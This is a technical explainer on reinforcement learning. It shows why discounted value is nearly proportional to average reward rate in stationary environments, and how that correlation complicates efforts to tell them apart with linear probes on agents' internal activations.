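# Why discounted value and average reward rate are hard to tell apart in stationary environments, and what separates them

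## Reward rate, discounted value and probes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent can summarise how it is doing by estimating its reward rate, which is the reward it collects per time step in the long run. It can also estimate discounted value, which is the total reward it can expect from its present position onward, with later rewards counting for less. In an environment that does not change, the two tend to rise and fall together, so a researcher who looks for one inside an agent may well find the other instead.

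Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained twelve neural-network agents in a flat simulated world with two patches of reward. A patch yields less reward with every step the agent spends in it, and recovers fully once the agent enters the other patch. Agents get no reward while travelling between patches, so the distance between them determines how rich the environment is. The agents collected more reward when the patches were close, and they adapted to distance by staying in a patch roughly ten steps longer for each extra metre.

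Suppose a researcher does an analysis that was not part of the experiment. She records the 256 memory units of one network in episodes with near and far patches, and fits a simple formula that predicts reward per step almost perfectly from their activity. The agent could be tracking its reward rate, since the network receives the previous step's reward as an input and so has what it needs to compute an average. But training did not require it to estimate reward rate. It required one part of the network, the critic, to estimate discounted value, which is also higher when the patches are close. The formula might therefore work just as well if the network represented only discounted value.

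### The two quantities

The usual mathematical model of an agent in its environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for the next state and the reward, which depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Stationary" here means that neither these probabilities nor the policy changes over time.

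With the policy fixed, the agent simply moves from state to state and picks up rewards. Under mild conditions the fraction of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed number, wherever it started, and these fractions make up the stationary state distribution. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, use them to define the reward rate: take the expected one-step reward in each state and average over states, weighting each by the fraction of time the agent spends there. Writing d(s) for that fraction and r(s) for the expected reward,

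ρ = Σ d(s) r(s).

Over a long enough run, total reward divided by the number of steps gives the reward rate, which the literature also calls the average reward or the gain.

The mild conditions exclude some environments. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, mention one that falls into two sets of states with no way across, which amounts to two environments with unrelated reward rates. Rich and poor blocks of trials in an animal experiment are much like this while each lasts, and so are foraging episodes with near and far patches. This report calls such a setting, with its own reward rate, a "context".

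Discounted value belongs to a state. It is the expected sum of future rewards from that state, where each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | start in s].

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which serves as a rough horizon of 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, interpret discounted value as the undiscounted sum of rewards for an agent whose life has a 1−γ chance of ending at every step. Such an agent lives 1/(1−γ) steps on average. The horizon is only rough because a bit over a third of the total weight lies beyond it in both examples.

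*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example that shows both quantities. An agent cycles through three states, from A to B to C and back to A. It gets a reward of 3 on the step from A to B and nothing on the other two steps, so its reward rate is 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, its discounted value is 11.07 in A, just before the reward; 8.97 in B, just after it; and 9.96 in C.

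### How an agent estimates them

No agent can wait for an infinite sum to finish before it learns. The critic gets round this by correcting one guess with a slightly later one. In state S it has a guess V(S). One step later it has an actual reward R and a guess V(S′) for the new state, and R + γV(S′) is a better-informed estimate of what V(S) was meant to be. So the critic moves its old guess a small fraction α of the way there:

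V(S) ← V(S) + α[R + γV(S′) − V(S)].

The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error. In the loop, with all guesses at zero and α = 0.1, the first lap raises V(A) to 0.3. On the last step of that lap, the agent moves from C back to A, and because V(A) is now above zero, V(C) rises to 0.027. V(B) first rises on the second lap. The effect of the reward spreads backward in this way, one state per lap here, until the guesses settle at the values above. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Richard Sutton and describe its modern form, in which a neural network replaces the table of guesses. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error over a batch of stored transitions.

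The reward rate appears nowhere in that update. An agent that wants it can keep a running average ρ̂ with a step size β:

ρ̂ ← ρ̂ + β(R − ρ̂).

This requires storing one number and doesn't use states or discounting. The average mostly reflects the last 1/β steps or so, so a larger β makes it respond faster to changes but also fluctuate more.

Three quantities are easy to confuse: the true reward rate, which is a fact about the environment and the policy whether or not the agent represents it; the agent's running average of reward; and the critic's value estimate. The loop keeps them separate. The table shows their values once learning has settled, with γ = 0.9 and an example running average with β = 0.1.

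| State the agent is in | True reward rate | Running average | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward comes next) | 1 | 0.90 | 11.07 |
| B (reward has just come) | 1 | 1.11 | 8.97 |
| C | 1 | 1.00 | 9.96 |

The true reward rate is constant. The running average peaks just after the reward because it reflects past rewards, while value peaks just before the reward because it reflects expected future rewards. Within this one context, the two estimates move in opposite directions, with a correlation of about −0.998. A smaller step size would flatten the running average; at β = 0.01 it stays within about 1% of the true rate. The resemblance between reward rate and value therefore appears when comparing contexts, not from moment to moment within one.

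The running average can also converge to the wrong value when an agent learns about one policy while following another, because the average tracks the reward the agent receives. Naik and colleagues tested this in a row of seven states, with a reward of 7 for stepping off the right end and 1 for stepping off the left. The policy under evaluation went left or right with equal probability and had a reward rate of 0.25. When the agent instead went right 70% of the time, its running average converged to around 0.5.

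Some algorithms store a reward rate by design. The differential methods of Wan and colleagues keep it as a single number beside the value estimates and adjust both with the same temporal-difference error, so we know where to find it. The harder case is an ordinary discounted agent with a memory, like the foragers, because it has no built-in reward rate and its network may or may not have learned one.

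### Why it matters which one an agent has

A reward rate is one number for a whole context, so it doesn't show which states are better than others, as *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) points out. An agent can use it to estimate how much reward it forgoes by spending time on something. *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* gives the example of someone who waits fifteen minutes for a bus and then takes a taxi. On the foraging account, the time to give up is when the reward forgone by waiting exceeds the reward still to be had. The same reasoning applies to how fast an animal acts. *Safety out of control*, which deals with the brain chemical dopamine, describes the average reward rate as an "opportunity cost for sloth", since an animal that acts slowly forgoes more reward in a rich environment. To compare the future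 rewards it can expect from different states, an agent needs value.

Maximising discounted value and maximising average reward rate can require different behaviour. According to the marginal value theorem, the classic result on foraging, an animal maximises its reward rate by leaving a patch when the patch yields less reward per step than the environment does on average. Wispinski and colleagues' agents stayed an average of 15.8 steps too long by that rule. When the comparison accounted for each agent's discount factor, the excess fell to 0.9 steps, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is how agents maximising discounted value should behave, but behaviour alone does not establish what their memory units contain.

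### What a linear probe does

A linear probe is about the simplest tool for looking inside a network. It computes a weighted sum of the network's activations plus a constant, w·z + b, where z is the list of activations at one moment. To train it, a researcher runs the agent, records z at many moments along with the correct value of the target quantity, and chooses the w and b that minimize the squared prediction error. This leaves the network unchanged. Many researchers add a penalty on large weights (ridge regression) to keep the probe from fitting noise.

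The probe then has to predict the target on data it has not seen. Moments from the same task resemble each other, so splitting the data needs some care. *From Memories to Maps* (2025), which studies networks that learn new tasks from the history they receive as input, kept each of its 600 tasks whole, using 90% of them to fit the decoders and 10% to test them.

The usual score for a probe is R² = 1 − SSE/SST, where SSE is the sum of the probe's squared errors and SST is the sum of squared differences between the target and its mean. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does only as well as guessing the mean scores 0. On new data, a probe can do worse than guessing the mean and score below 0. Some studies instead report the correlation r between prediction and target, which runs from −1 to 1. R² equals r² for a least-squares line with an intercept, on the data used to fit it.

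Probes for value work in practice. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.834 for a ridge probe that estimates value mainly from the internal states of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and none of the seven more complicated nonlinear probes tested had a higher correlation. A good score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, trained probes to rank the available moves of language-model agents in a grid-navigation task. In 34% to 58% of the states, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the agent chose a worse one.

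A probe for the true reward rate can't be evaluated on data from a single stationary context, because the target is then a constant. SST is zero, R² is undefined, and a probe with every weight at zero and b = ρ predicts the target perfectly without using the activations. The data therefore have to come from several contexts with different reward rates. But the target still takes only one value per context, so anything encoded in the activations that reliably rises or falls with reward rate across contexts will help predict it. In the foraging case, that could be the distance between patches. It could also be value, because its average over a context's states, weighted by the time spent in each, is exactly proportional to the reward rate as long as γ is fixed.

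Correlated predictors cause a similar problem in ordinary regression. If two predictors have correlation r, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1−r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. This ratio, called the variance inflation factor, is about 5 at r = 0.9 and about 50 at r = 0.99. At r = 0.99, the standard errors are therefore about seven times as large, and reaching the same precision would take about fifty times as much data. Such predictors are called near-collinear, and a regression on them can show that at least one matters but can hardly show which. In probing, reward rate and value are targets instead of predictors, but their correlation still makes them hard to separate. If it is 0.99 in the data, a probe that captures value perfectly and nothing else will, after rescaling, have an R² of 0.98 for reward rate.

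When contexts are stationary and γ is close to 1, very little in the data distinguishes reward rate from discounted value. Other closely related targets can be easier to separate. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes a case from the board game Othello, in which linear probes on a network trained on game records told black pieces from white with 62–75% accuracy, but told the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. The colour that belongs to the current player changes whenever the turn passes, so ordinary games contain many positions on which the two labellings disagree.

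## Why discounted value is mostly the reward rate times a constant

If we average discounted value over the states an agent visits, weighting each by the time spent there, we get the reward rate multiplied by 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is exact for every γ below 1. For a single state the relation is only approximate, and its accuracy depends on γ and on how long the agent's starting state keeps affecting its rewards.

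### The exact average

Suppose someone places the agent in a random state drawn from the stationary state distribution d(s). What makes this distribution stationary is that if it describes where the agent is now, it also describes where the agent will be one step later, and therefore after two steps, or a thousand. The expected reward at every future step is then the same number, Σ d(s) r(s), which is the reward rate. Discounting multiplies these equal expectations by 1, γ, γ² and so on, which gives

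Σ d(s) V(s) = ρ + γρ + γ²ρ + … = ρ/(1−γ).

We can check this with the three-state loop described earlier, which pays 3 once per lap, or 1 per step on average. At γ = 0.9, its three values average 10, which is 1/(1−0.9).

Dewanto and Gallagher prove the same result from the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state equals its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The next state has the same distribution as the current one, so averaging both sides over states gives V̄ = ρ + γV̄, where V̄ is the average value. Solving for V̄ gives ρ/(1−γ). This proof is useful later because training pushes a critic towards satisfying the Bellman equation.

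The result goes back at least to Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. They study agents that observe their state only incompletely. Such an agent can't look up the value of its current state, so they define value for a distribution over states instead. Consequently, as Naik and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper on discounting, ranking policies by state-averaged discounted value gives the same order as ranking them by reward rate, for any γ.

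Value in a single state can be far from the average across states, even when that average is exactly the reward rate times a constant. At γ = 0, value is just the next reward, so it is 3 in state A and 0 in B and C, and the average is 1, the reward rate. In a richer loop that gives a reward of 6 per lap, the values are 6, 0 and 0. Value in B and C is the same in both loops, so it can't be used to tell which loop the agent is in. At γ = 0.9, the rich loop's values are 22.14, 17.93 and 19.93, all far above 11.07, the highest value in the poor loop.

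### State by state

To see what happens in a single state, subtract ρ from every reward before discounting. Over the whole future this removes ρ(1 + γ + γ² + …), or ρ/(1−γ), from the value of every state. What remains is

h(s) = E[(R₁ − ρ) + γ(R₂ − ρ) + γ²(R₃ − ρ) + … | start in s],

and therefore V(s) = ρ/(1−γ) + h(s), again exactly. Call ρ/(1−γ) the offset and h the centred value. The offset is the same in every state. The centred value measures how far the rewards expected from this particular state run above or below the reward rate, and its time-weighted average over states is zero.

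Raising γ brings more future steps into the sum, and each one adds about ρ to the value of every state. A step adds to the centred value only if the starting state still affects the reward expected that far ahead, and this effect usually fades. After enough steps, agents that started in different states have the same chance of being in any given state, and each can expect ρ per step from then on. So the offset grows from 10ρ at γ = 0.9 to 100ρ at γ = 0.99 and 1,000ρ at γ = 0.999, while the centred value approaches a finite limit.

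That limit is the differential value, the undiscounted sum of R − ρ over the future. Splitting the centred value into its limit and whatever is left over gives the form that the literature usually states:

V(s) = ρ/(1−γ) + differential value of s + error,

where the error goes to zero as γ approaches 1. It first appeared in the work of Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, who treated the undiscounted problem as a limiting case of the discounted one. Miller and Veinott later gave the complete series of which these are the leading terms, and many papers cite the version in Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes. It is a Laurent series, meaning a power series that may include negative powers. Here the negative power is the 1/(1−γ) in the offset.

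The loop is simple enough to write the series out. The value of state A is 3/(1−γ³), which expands to

V(A) = 1/(1−γ) + 1 + ⅔(1−γ) + …

At γ = 0.9 these three terms come to 10 + 1 + 0.067 = 11.067, against a true value of 11.070.

How close to 1 does γ have to be? Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2002), in *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning*, derive a bound that helps to answer this. Suppose the effect of the starting state on expected reward is at most M to begin with and shrinks by at least a factor λ per step. Then the differential value is at most M/(1−λ) in size, as a root mean square over states, and the error is at most

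Mλ(1−γ) / [(1−λ)(1−γλ)].

With M = 1 and λ = 0.9, the bound on the differential value is 10. The bound on the error is 4.7 at γ = 0.9, 0.83 at γ = 0.99 and 0.09 at γ = 0.999. So γ = 0.99 counts as close to 1 if the starting point stops mattering within about ten steps, but not if it matters for a thousand.

In an extreme case, the agent starts 100 steps from the loop, receives no reward on the way, and never returns to the starting point. The reward rate is still 1. At γ = 0.9, the value of the starting point is nearly zero, although the offset is 10. At γ = 0.99, the value is 37 and the offset is 100, and at γ = 0.999, they are 906 and 1,000. The exact formula holds in all three cases, but at γ = 0.9 the centred value is about −10 and cancels almost all of the offset.

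### The loop in numbers

*Reward Centering* (Naik et al., 2024) uses the loop to show how the two parts behave as γ rises. From A, the reward of 3 comes on the next step and every third step after that, so V(A) = 3/(1−γ³). The first reward comes one step later from C, which multiplies the value by γ, and two steps later from B, which multiplies it by γ². The table gives each value as offset plus centred value, recomputed to three decimals.

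| Discount factor | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.148 = 5 + 1.148 | 3.934 = 5 − 1.066 | 4.918 = 5 − 0.082 |
| 0.9 | 11.070 = 10 + 1.070 | 8.967 = 10 − 1.033 | 9.963 = 10 − 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 101.007 = 100 + 1.007 | 98.997 = 100 − 1.003 | 99.997 = 100 − 0.003 |
| Differential value (limit of the centred part) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

As γ rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the offset grows twentyfold, but no centred value changes by more than 0.15. The largest centred value falls from 23% of the offset at γ = 0.8 to 11% at γ = 0.9 and 1% at γ = 0.99.

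The differential value of 1 in the last row is an average of running totals. Starting from A, the rewards minus the reward rate are 2, −1, −1, repeating, so their running total cycles through 2, 1, 0 and never converges. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, notes that periodic environments, in which the agent can return to a state only at regular intervals, need this kind of averaged limit. Discounted values don't need it, because the discounted sum converges whether or not the environment is periodic.

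Schneckenreither also gives an example in which very little of a value concerns the agent's current choice. The agent repeatedly moves from a middle state to its left or right neighbour and back. Each round trip earns a single reward of 2, which comes on the way out if the agent goes left and on the way back if it goes right. Going left is better because the reward comes one step sooner. At γ = 0.99, the value of going left is 100.502, and the value of going right once and left ever after is 100.482. The agent must therefore choose based on a difference of 0.02 between two values of about 100, nearly all of which is offset.

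The offset dominates in these examples partly because the reward rate is far from zero. Adding a constant c to every reward raises the reward rate by c and every value by c/(1−γ), but it doesn't change the centred values, as Naik and colleagues point out. If we subtract 1 from every reward in the loop, the rewards become 2, −1 and −1, the reward rate becomes zero, and the discounted values equal the centred values. The reward rate is also close to zero in many games because, as Schneckenreither observes, designers usually give a reward only for the final victory or defeat. In business problems, where profit or cost comes in at almost every step, the offset is usually by far the largest part of the value.

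### Values that an agent has learned

So far V has been the true discounted value. A critic has only an estimate of it, and when there are too many states for a table, the critic has to build that estimate from a limited set of features. Despite the approximation errors, the average of the estimate over states keeps the same relation to the reward rate.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy compare two algorithms for training linear critics, which estimate value as a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. The discounted critic uses temporal-difference learning, and one of its features is constant across states. The average-reward critic has no discount factor and no constant feature, but keeps a separate running average of reward and subtracts it from each reward. Both learn from the experience of an agent following a fixed policy.

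Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's main result has two parts. First, once learning has settled, the state-average of the discounted critic's estimates is exactly ρ/(1−γ) for every γ below 1, however poorly the features capture the differences between states. Second, as γ approaches 1, the estimated differences between states converge to those the average-reward critic learns. They describe the constant part of the discounted value function as an encoding of the average reward.

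The average is exact because temporal-difference learning settles only when no weight tends to move up or down on average. For the weight on the constant feature, the average temporal-difference error must therefore be zero: ρ + γV̄ − V̄ = 0. This is the equation from Dewanto and Gallagher's proof, with estimated values in place of true ones. The argument uses only this one weight, so it should also apply to a neural critic with a bias term in its output layer, provided training has settled and the data come from the current policy.

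The constant feature is essential, though. In the loop at γ = 0.9, if the critic's only feature is 1 in state A and 0 elsewhere, learning settles at a value of 3 in A and 0 in B and C, so the average is 1 instead of 10. If the critic has only the constant feature, every state gets a value of 10, which is the correct offset but doesn't capture any differences between states.

This second critic turns out to be a familiar object. Its only number is c, the value it assigns to every state, and the learning rule is c ← c + α(R + γc − c). Multiply through by 1−γ and write m for (1−γ)c:

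m ← m + α(1−γ)(R − m).

This is the running average of reward described earlier, with a step size of α(1−γ). A discounted critic that cannot distinguish between states therefore estimates the reward rate multiplied by a constant.

This average changes slowly. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the step size is 0.001, so the average reflects roughly the last thousand steps. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that a discounted critic can learn in nearly the same way as an average-reward critic when γ is close to 1, but only if the designer scales up the constant feature as γ rises. They suspect that some earlier experiments found faster learning with average-reward methods because this feature was poorly scaled, not because those methods have a deeper advantage. Naik and colleagues' reward centring, which subtracts an estimated reward rate from the rewards during learning, also removes the need for the critic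 to learn a large offset.

Value iteration starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to all states, choosing the best action in each. The standard guarantee is that the largest error shrinks by a factor γ with every sweep, which is very slow when γ is close to 1. *Revisiting Value Iteration* (Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann, 2025) instead measures progress by the gap between the highest and lowest value, which ignores any offset common to all states. It proves that errors measured this way shrink faster than the standard guarantee implies if there is a single best policy, and it is aperiodic and keeps the agent circulating in one set of states in the long run.

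So the common offset can converge much more slowly than the differences between states. If the policy is fixed and all values start at zero, their state-average after n sweeps is ρ(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, this is about 63ρ after 100 sweeps, compared with a final value of 100ρ. The average is still proportional to the reward rate, so after the same number of sweeps, the average values in a high-reward and a low-reward environment would have the same ratio as the reward rates.

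### What the relation depends on

The derivations assumed a fixed policy, but agents with different discount factors may choose different policies. Schneckenreither describes an agent that can choose between two loops. The printer loop takes five steps and ends with a reward of 5, for a reward rate of 1. The mail loop takes ten steps and ends with a reward of 20, for a reward rate of 2. An agent that maximises discounted value picks the printer loop if γ is below about 0.803 and the mail loop if it is above. At γ = 0.80, the values at the point of choice are 3.05 for the printer loop and 3.01 for the mail loop; at γ = 0.81, they are 3.30 and 3.42. Raising γ from 0.80 to 0.81 therefore doubles the agent's reward rate and increases its offset from 5 to about 10.5.

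This doesn't contradict the finding that state-averaged value ranks policies by reward rate at any γ. At γ = 0.80, the state-averaged value is correctly lower for the printer loop (5) than for the mail loop (10). But the agent chooses by comparing the values of its options from its current state, where the smaller, earlier reward has the higher discounted value. The formula remains exact within each loop, but ρ can change with γ because γ affects which loop the agent chooses.

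Rewards and transition probabilities must also stay the same over time, because value depends on the future and the offset is accurate only if the future resembles the long-run average. Suppose the loop has always given a reward of 3 per lap but will give 6 from the next lap onward, and the agent's values account for this. At γ = 0.9, the value of A is already 19.14 instead of 11.07, though the current lap still averages only 1 per step. Multiplying the agent's values by 1−γ would give a blend of the old and new reward rates, weighted mostly toward the new one.

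Termination is a more drastic change of the same kind. To model a task that ends, researchers usually add a final state in which the agent stays forever and receives no reward. As Dewanto and Gallagher note, the long-run reward rate is then zero under every policy. If the loop shuts down after ten laps, its offset is also zero, yet at γ = 0.9 the value of A is 10.60 at the start and 3 on the last lap. The formula still holds, but it is useless because the whole value is now centred value. The ρ in the equation is no longer what an observer would naturally call the reward rate, which is 1 per step while the loop runs. This problem doesn't arise if a new episode begins and the agent's value estimates carry on across the restart, because the restart is then just another transition.

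According to Naik and colleagues' 2019 paper, the identity for average value holds for any discount weights that depend only on delay and have a finite sum, not just geometric ones. That sum replaces 1/(1−γ) as the constant. For example, an agent that adds up its next ten rewards and ignores the rest has an average value of exactly 10ρ. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1+κt) for some positive κ, and the sum of these weights grows without limit. With κ = 1, the first ten weights add up to 2.9, the first thousand to 7.5 and the first million to 14.4. Cutting off the sum after a fixed number of steps restores proportionality, but the constant then depends on the cutoff. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that these alternative schemes lack the Laurent series decomposition that geometric discounting has.

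The remaining condition is that the policy leads to a single recurrent class, which is a set of states that the agent keeps circulating among and never leaves once it has entered. Every state then leads to the same long-run reward rate, including states the agent visits only once, like those on the 100-step approach to the loop. If there are two or more recurrent classes, the reward rate depends on which one the agent ends up in. Mustafin and colleagues make the condition precise by adding a term to the Bellman equation that keeps values finite even at γ = 1. The resulting equation has a unique solution at γ = 1 if and only if there is a single recurrent class under the policy.

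An environment might contain both the loop that gives a reward of 3 and the loop that gives 6, with no way to move between them. At γ = 0.9, the offset is 10 in the first loop and 20 in the second. A state from which the agent enters either loop with equal probability has an offset of 15. This corresponds to a reward rate of 1.5, which no single run will have. Within any one context, such as either loop, all differences in value are differences in centred value. Between contexts, the offset also changes, by the difference in reward rate multiplied by 1/(1−γ).

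## How strong the correlation is and what sets it

If a researcher pools data from several contexts, the correlation between value and reward rate depends on how much the offset varies between contexts compared with how much the centred value h varies within them. We can calculate this correlation exactly.

### The formula

For each data point, the researcher picks a context at random, then draws a state from that context's stationary distribution. She records the context's reward rate ρ and the state's discounted value, V = ρ/(1−γ) + h. The discount factor γ is the same in every context.

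The centred value averages zero in every context, so its covariance with ρ is zero. This leaves

Cov(V, ρ) = Var(ρ)/(1−γ)

Var(V) = Var(ρ)/(1−γ)² + W,

where W is the variance of h within a context, averaged over contexts. The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by both variances, which simplifies to

r² = Var(ρ) / (Var(ρ) + (1−γ)²W).

The formula is exact for every γ below 1, provided that the states come from each context's stationary distribution and the contexts don't all have the same reward rate.

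Multiplying value by 1−γ makes the formula easier to interpret and doesn't affect correlations. The scaled value is ρ + (1−γ)h, which is the reward rate plus a disturbance that averages zero in each context. The correlation is high when the disturbance is small compared with the differences in reward rate. As γ approaches 1, h approaches a finite limit, so the disturbance shrinks in proportion to 1−γ and its variance in proportion to (1−γ)². A horizon ten times longer therefore reduces the variance about a hundredfold.

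The variance inflation factor, 1/(1−r²), becomes 1 + Var(ρ)/((1−γ)²W). Once γ is close to 1, it grows with the square of the horizon.

The formula also applies to a critic's estimates if their average in each context has settled at ρ/(1−γ). The variance of the estimates then replaces that of the true values. A crude critic's estimates therefore correlate more strongly with the average reward rate than an accurate critic's do. A critic that can distinguish the contexts but not the states within them assigns every state its context's ρ/(1−γ), so W is zero and r is exactly 1.

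### Two loops in numbers

Take the three-state loop from before, with two equally likely contexts. One pays 3 per lap and the other 6, so the reward rates are 1 and 2, and Var(ρ) is 0.25. In the poor loop, the variance of the centred value works out to 2/(1+γ+γ²). Doubling the rewards doubles every centred value and so quadruples the variance. The average over the two loops is W = 5/(1+γ+γ²), and therefore

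r² = 1 / (1 + 20(1−γ)²/(1+γ+γ²)).

At γ = 0.9, W is 1.845. Multiplying it by (1−γ)² gives 0.018, compared with 0.25 for the variance of the reward rate. The table gives the results for several discount factors, and for a much longer loop discussed below.

| Discount factor | Rough horizon (steps) | r, 3-state loops | Variance inflation factor, 3-state loops | r, 100-state loops | Variance inflation factor, 100-state loops |
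|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.51 | 1.3 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.87 | 4.1 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.965 | 14.6 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.9997 | 1,486 | 0.74 | 2.2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.999997 | about 150,000 | 0.996 | 121 |

At γ = 0.5, value and reward rate are only moderately correlated in the short loops, and a regression could separate them fairly easily. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, the variance inflation factor is near 1,500, which makes standard errors almost 40 times as large as with uncorrelated predictors.

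Differences in reward rate much smaller than twofold can also produce a very high correlation. Schneckenreither describes a grid of four squares, one of which is the goal. At the goal, the agent gets a reward of 10 and moves to a random square. Every other move earns a random reward between 0 and 8, minus 1 if the agent bumps into the edge. The best policy has a reward rate of 7, so the offset at γ = 0.99 is 700, while the centred values run from about −4.1 to 1.9. If every reward in a second grid is 10% higher, its reward rate is 7.7, and the correlation between value and reward rate over both grids is 0.998.

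The rewards in this example are very noisy, but the noise doesn't affect the correlation. Value is an expected sum, so two environments with the same transitions and expected rewards have the same values, however much the actual rewards fluctuate. Noise would affect an agent's running average and slow the critic's learning.

### Slow environments

The last two columns of the table are for a loop of 100 states with one reward per lap, which is 100 in one context and 200 in the other. The reward rates are again 1 and 2, but at γ = 0.99 the correlation is only 0.74.

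This is because value now changes a lot over a lap. It falls from 158 just before the reward to 58 just after in the poor loop, and from 315 to 117 in the rich loop. An agent that has just collected its reward in the rich loop therefore has a lower value than one about to collect its reward in the poor loop. In the three-state loops at the same γ, every value is within about 1% of its context's offset.

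What matters is how the length of a lap compares with the horizon. For a pair of loops like these, with N states, a horizon of H = 1/(1−γ) steps and N no larger than H, the formula is close to

r² ≈ 1 / (1 + 0.83(N/H)²).

A 100-state loop with a 100-step horizon and a 1,000-state loop with a 1,000-step horizon both have a correlation of about 0.74. We can therefore infer little about the correlation from a discount factor of 0.99 until we know how slow the environment is.

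For environments with random transitions, the usual measure of slowness is the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state keeps affecting where the agent is likely to be. Jin and Sidford (2021), in *Towards Tight Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Average-reward MDPs*, define it as the number of steps until the absolute differences between the agent's state probabilities and the stationary distribution add up to at most ½, whatever the starting state. They prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, (1−γ)V differs from the reward rate by at most a constant times the mixing time divided by the horizon, 1/(1−γ).

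A small example with random transitions shows the effect. An agent moves between a productive state and a barren state, with the same chance of switching at every step. The productive state pays 2 per step in the poor context and 4 in the rich one, and the barren state pays nothing. The agent spends half its time in each, so the reward rates are once more 1 and 2. With γ = 0.99, the correlation depends on how long the agent typically stays in a state:

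| Average stay in a state (steps) | Mixing time (steps) | Correlation of value with reward rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.9995 |
| 20 | 7 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 69 | 0.53 |
| 2,000 | 693 | 0.33 |

In the last row, where stays last 2,000 steps and the horizon is 100, value's correlation with the long-run reward rate is only 0.33. Value mostly reflects the state the agent is in now, but so would a running average of recent reward. With a step size of 0.01, which makes it cover roughly the last hundred steps, the running average has a correlation of 0.96 with value. Each state is in effect a context of its own, with a local reward rate of zero or twice the long-run rate. Long stays therefore weaken the link between value and the long-run reward rate, but they can leave value closely tied to a short-term average.

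This could easily happen in practice. In *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (2021), Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues joined seven Atari video games into one large environment in which trained agents moved from game to game at random. They measured how long a run had to be before its average reward came close to the true reward rate. With 10,000 steps per game, 70,000 steps were enough only if they tolerated an error of more than 30%. The required time grew roughly in proportion to both the number of games and the time spent in each. They estimate by extrapolation that getting within 10% would take about 5 billion steps in a common research setting, with six games of 50 million steps each. The values of an agent with a horizon of 100 or 1,000 steps reflect the game it is playing, so a researcher studying such an agent should treat each game as a context.

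We can guarantee a high correlation without working out every value by using the span, which is the difference between the highest and lowest differential value. Hong and Tewari (2025), in *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs*, use a lemma by Wei and colleagues which shows that, in every state, (1−γ)V differs from the reward rate by at most (1−γ) times the span. The lemma is stated for the best policy, but it also applies to any fixed policy, because we can imagine an environment that offers the agent no other choice. So W is at most the average squared span. For the three-state loops at γ = 0.99, this guarantees a correlation of at least 0.998. For the 100-state loops, it guarantees only 0.30, while the actual correlation is 0.74.

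The span is in turn at most four times the mixing time when rewards are between 0 and 1, as *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP* (2022) proves. The same paper gives an example of an environment that takes a long time to explore but mixes quickly. The agent moves from state x to state y with probability 1/D at each step and always returns on the next step. As D grows, reaching y takes longer and longer, but the mixing time stays bounded because the agent is almost always in x regardless of where it started. So a rarely reached state does not by itself make an environment mix slowly.

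Research on whether discounting leads an agent to good behaviour also compares the horizon with the mixing time. Baxter and Bartlett (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, an older paper that appeared online only recently, study agents that improve their policy by following the gradient of the reward rate. Discounted values give only an approximate gradient, with an error of at most a constant times the mixing time divided by the horizon. They don't recommend an extremely long horizon, however, because it makes the gradient estimates noisier. According to *EVAL* (2025), which presents a learning algorithm for average reward, a discounted agent needs a horizon longer than the mixing time to estimate the best policy accurately. In an experiment in that paper, a discount factor calculated from the mixing speed separated low-reward settings from high-reward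 ones.

Long horizons help a discounted agent maximise its reward rate, but they also make its values nearly proportional to that rate, so the two are hard to tell apart.

### Averaging over blocks

Experimenters often divide a recording into blocks, each in a single context, and analyse one average per block. Averaging removes the only variation that distinguishes value from reward rate.

If a block samples states in proportion to the stationary distribution, its centred values average to zero, so W drops out of the formula and r is 1 for any γ, even γ = 0. In the three-state loops at γ = 0.5, the correlation is 0.51 across single steps but exactly 1 across blocks of 30 steps, which contain ten full laps. Blocks of 31 steps that start at a random point contain one extra state, and the correlation is still 0.9985. With random transitions, blocks must be much longer than the mixing time before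 their averages settle in the same way.

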